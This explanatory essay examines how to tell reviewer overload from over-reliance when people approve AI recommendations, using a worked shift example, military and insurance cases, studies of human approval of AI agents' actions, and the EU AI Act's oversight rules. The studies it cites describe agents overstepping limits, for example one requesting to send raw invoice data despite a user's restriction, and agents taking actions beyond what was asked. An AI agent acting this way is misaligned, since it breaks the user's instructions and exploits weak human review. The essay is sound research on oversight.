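Step 2 has a weakness when staff lack training, because it assumes the expertise that the role requires, which the person in the role may not have. Imagine that an office hires an officer who has never learned to read a payslip. An officer with the proper expertise could recognise the contradiction, so the evidence seems to count as accessible. Yet the new officer is no more able to find the mistake than the trained officer who had five seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues could count having to learn payroll accounting as an unreasonable cost, which would exclude the untrained officer's error too.

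The disagreement about Kelly's account gives this some support. The Notre Dame reviewer imagines a basketball referee who misapplies a rule in the same way against both teams, and argues that he is incompetent but not biased, although he systematically departs from the rules. An untrained officer who accepts every recommendation because she cannot evaluate any of them is in a similar position. But the comparison covers only mistakes she lacked the skill to find. She would not need training to notice that the software had the wrong name on a claim.

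### What to call the excluded cases

An error that isn't automation bias still needs a name, or it may go unrecorded. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest "wrongful use or malicious misuse". "Malicious" implies an intent to harm, which many overloaded offices lack. "Misuse" is confusing because Parasuraman and Riley use it to mean over-reliance, and the exclusion is meant to distinguish these errors from over-reliance. "Wrongful use" is better, but it doesn't specify who did wrong or what they did.

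Parasuraman and Riley call a manager's part in this "abuse of automation". The term fits an office that installs fast software and then sets a five-second limit because the software can keep up. However, it describes the decision that led to the errors, not what the officer does.

"Nominal review" describes that part well. The office records a human check, but the officer has no real opportunity to find or correct a mistake. The term does not imply that she was careless or that anyone abused anything. After an earthquake, a hospital might have to let software sort patients faster than its doctors can read the results. The doctors' review would be nominal, but using the software might still be the right decision.

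## Separating overload from over-reliance in practice

When reviewers keep approving a system's mistakes, their employer needs to know whether the reviewers could have caught them. If there are more cases than reviewers can check, the employer can't tell this from any single miss. It is easier to estimate how many mistakes a diligent reviewer would have caught under the same load and compare that with how many the reviewers did catch.

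### One shift, 300 cases

In an invented office, one reviewer has an eight-hour shift to approve or correct 300 recommendations from an AI system. A proper check takes six minutes, so she has time for 480 ÷ 6 = 80 checks. Fifteen of the recommendations are wrong. If she picks 80 cases at random and never overlooks a mistake in a case she checks, she will on average catch

15 × 80 ÷ 300 = 4

mistakes and miss 11. If she actually misses 14, the load does not explain three of those misses, because a diligent reviewer with the same amount of time would have caught three more.

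Small changes to the assumptions hardly affect this result. If a check reveals only 90% of mistakes, the diligent reviewer catches 3.6. If approving an unchecked case takes ten seconds, she has time for about 73 checks and catches about 3.7. Which cases she checks matters far more. The software might flag the 80 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores, and these might include 12 of the 15 mistakes.

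| How a diligent reviewer spends the shift | Caught | Missed | Of 14 actual misses, not explained by load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes each on 80 random cases | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 96 seconds each on all 300, catching 30% of mistakes | 4.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Six minutes each on the 80 marked cases | 12 | 3 | 11 |

The last row is a fair standard only if the reviewer could have known which cases were risky. An investigator who works out the pattern afterwards has information the reviewer lacked. The middle row shows why the official check may not be the only acceptable one. A quick look at every case catches more mistakes than 80 thorough checks if it reveals more than about 27% of mistakes, so someone who never completes a six-minute check may still be working well.

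One bad shift also proves little, because even the perfect checker who chooses at random would, by bad luck, catch at most one mistake on about 6% of shifts. Over ten such shifts, the same checker would catch about 40 of 150 mistakes and almost never fewer than 25, so a reviewer who caught only ten would need another explanation.

The 14 misses cannot be divided into 11 caused by the load and three caused by the reviewer. She may be missing 14 because she properly checks only 20 cases, a quarter of what she has time for. If the office hired three more people, each reviewer would have 75 cases and enough time to check them all. But if each still properly checked only a quarter, together they would catch about four mistakes. If the office hired no one but she checked every case she had time for, she would also catch four. If the office hired the three people and all four reviewers checked every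 case, they would catch all 15. Because either remedy alone prevents only about three misses, an office that tries just one may wrongly conclude that it misdiagnosed the problem.

### What to look for in the records

The calculation shows that some misses need another explanation, but it might be lack of skill or fear of blame rather than over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias in court. Re-running a review process as an experiment could supply more evidence, but they think it would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine people's working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions.

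When reviews are time-stamped, the spread of review times is more informative than the average. An average of 96 seconds per case could come from 80 thorough checks and 220 instant approvals, or from a quick look at every case. If the reviewer finished all 300 cases by mid-morning and had nothing else to do, lack of time doesn't explain why her checks were brief.

Time stamps can also include time that a submission spends waiting for review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably spent in a queue, so the rise doesn't show that reviewers took more care. They approved 30.1% of submissions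 in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half, and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains why reviewers approved more of the agents' code with fewer comments. General leniency does not explain it, because approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period. But they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, approving more of it with less comment was reasonable.

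A log of opened records helps to show whether a reviewer looked at the evidence, although some of Manzey's participants opened every necessary reading and still did not take it in. Planted errors test the reviewer's decisions more directly. Laux and Ruschemeier note that investigators often don't know what the right decision would have been, a problem that planted errors also help with. We assumed that 15 recommendations in the invented office were wrong, but a real employer can be sure only about the errors it planted. Those errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to remove any that slip through before they harm a claimant or patient.

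Changing the conditions gives the most informative evidence. The office could give some reviewers the same cases and the same amount of time but hide the recommendations, to get an unaided baseline. It could also give its usual reviewers a quiet shift with 75 cases. A reviewer who catches nearly every mistake on the quiet shift was probably overloaded before. One who still misses most of them either relies too much on the software or lacks the skill to find them, and the results from the group without recommendations help to show which.

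### Target lists and batches of claims

Nobody has published evidence of this quality for the best-known real cases. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to produce lists of possible human targets from large amounts of data. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reports that analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. The army has disputed such accounts and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

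Some writers have called the reported approvals automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reject that label, but only to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify a target or act on what they found. The reported speed doesn't show whether they lacked that time. An analyst might approve a target in seconds because commanders demanded that pace, or because the analyst trusted the list and saw no need to spend longer. To distinguish these reasons, an investigator would need to know how many targets each analyst had to process, how long a proper check took, and what happened to analysts who asked for more time. The reason may also differ between analysts.

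In a similar case, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed denials of payment in batches after software flagged the claims. By ProPublica's account, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

If the figures are right, the doctors cannot have read most of the files. But 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each add up to 100 hours, so the average alone does not rule out that they spent six minutes on each of 1,000 claims, or one in 300. The reported batches are stronger evidence, because a doctor who signs many denials at once has not considered them individually. If the company expected doctors to work this way, the review was nominal, whatever they thought of the software. If they had the time and freedom to open the files,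 over-reliance becomes more plausible. Even then, a denial does not show that anyone believed the software was right, because denying claims saves the insurer money.

### The Patriot shootings

Investigators know more about the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the army made automatic engagement the default in its 2002 guidance and warned that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews too little practice in judgment. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and procedures that did not suit the mission.

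Over-reliance is as plausible here as a shortage of time. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that crews had learned from guidance, training and the system's earlier success to react quickly and trust it. If so, the over-reliance began with the army, well before any crew had to decide in seconds.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same kind of comparison in a simulator. They would show trained crews the same radar tracks for the same number of seconds, but hide the system's classification from half the crews.

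The US Navy's AEGIS system is a loose comparison. It works much like Patriot, but the navy involves several sailors in identifying each aircraft and trains them to doubt parts of the system. In 1988 the crew of one AEGIS ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military one. Extreme stress can evidently lead people to disregard a correct system as well as to follow a faulty one, so a fatal error under pressure is not by itself evidence of automation bias.

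Time pressure explains much less in another of Kahn and colleagues' cases, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices in Britain. Prosecutions take months, so officials had plenty of time to ask why so many of these people had apparently turned to theft. Kahn and colleagues attribute the failure partly to automation bias, but some officials may instead have doubted the software and deferred to it to protect themselves or the Post Office.

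### Approving what AI agents ask to do

Many AI agents create a new kind of caseload by asking a person for permission before they delete a file, send a message or run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently don't agree to everything.

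Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% figure does not show over-reliance. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anyone who read the request could see the dangerous command, so these failures are much closer to automation bias than an approval rate is. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. The decline might reflect growing trust, fatigue or a wish to finish. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission requests in its product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

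The request often lacks the evidence a person would need to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report" that it has filled with raw invoice data. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

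In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays, three of which appear here.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| User's instructions and a full log, in time order | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
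| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People who saw only the short description approved most of the unsafe requests. Many of these errors were not automation bias, because the display left out the user's restriction and the file's history. Reviewers who saw the full log had that evidence and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

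Better evidence also takes longer to read, which adds to workload. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At the median times in the experiment, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and over two hours with the full log. If an employer adds the log without allowing for that time, people may stop reading it.

Reducing the number of approval requests does not necessarily make people more careful with the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about certain kinds of action, which cut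 the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9. The group with rules blocked less of the overreach, by about 20 percentage points. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Eighteen decisions are not a heavy load, so overwork is unlikely to explain these approvals. But some participants may have approved the extra actions because they liked them. An action can go beyond a request without being a mistake, yet Yan counted any approval of such an action as a failure to block overreach.

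Surveys suggest that developers recognise the problem in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Workload is probably part of the reason, since 69% of all respondents said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may also reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have few records to help them tell these causes apart.

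### Who has to act under the EU AI Act

The employer usually decides how many cases each person reviews, but the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias only in its rules for the companies that supply AI systems, which it calls providers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on a system too much. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

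Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of the bias. A provider controls the display and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and much of the working environment. In the invented office, the provider could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, and the reviewer would still have time for only 80 checks. They therefore read the two articles together and conclude that deployers should also have to enable awareness, as far as they control the causes.

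They also criticise the emphasis on awareness. Redistributing work can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a provider may assume that including a notice is enough to meet the duty. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives another reason to doubt this emphasis. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about security problems also differs from knowing about one's own bias.

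Article 26 does not mention workload, but "support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job. Checking all 300 cases in the invented office would take 30 hours, which would require four reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A deployer that cannot afford four reviewers could reduce the number of cases or openly check only a sample. It should not record all 300 cases as reviewed by a human if its staff have time to check only 80.

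Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the person in charge needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. A deployer could use these conditions as a checklist. An overloaded reviewer and an over-trusting one may both lack knowledge of the case, so the checklist can show that oversight is failing but may not show whether overload or over-reliance is the cause. It can also reveal other faults, such as when nobody processes a reviewer's corrections.

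A nominal review may also create legal problems under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a computed score, even when a person could formally decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

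As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending EU regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the main changes as adjustments to deadlines, supervisors' powers and the mechanisms for applying the rules. The high-risk duties of providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both groups must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Data Protection Report, 2026).

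The delay leaves time to settle what effective oversight requires. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so the requirements can change as the evidence does. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The others were still in development.
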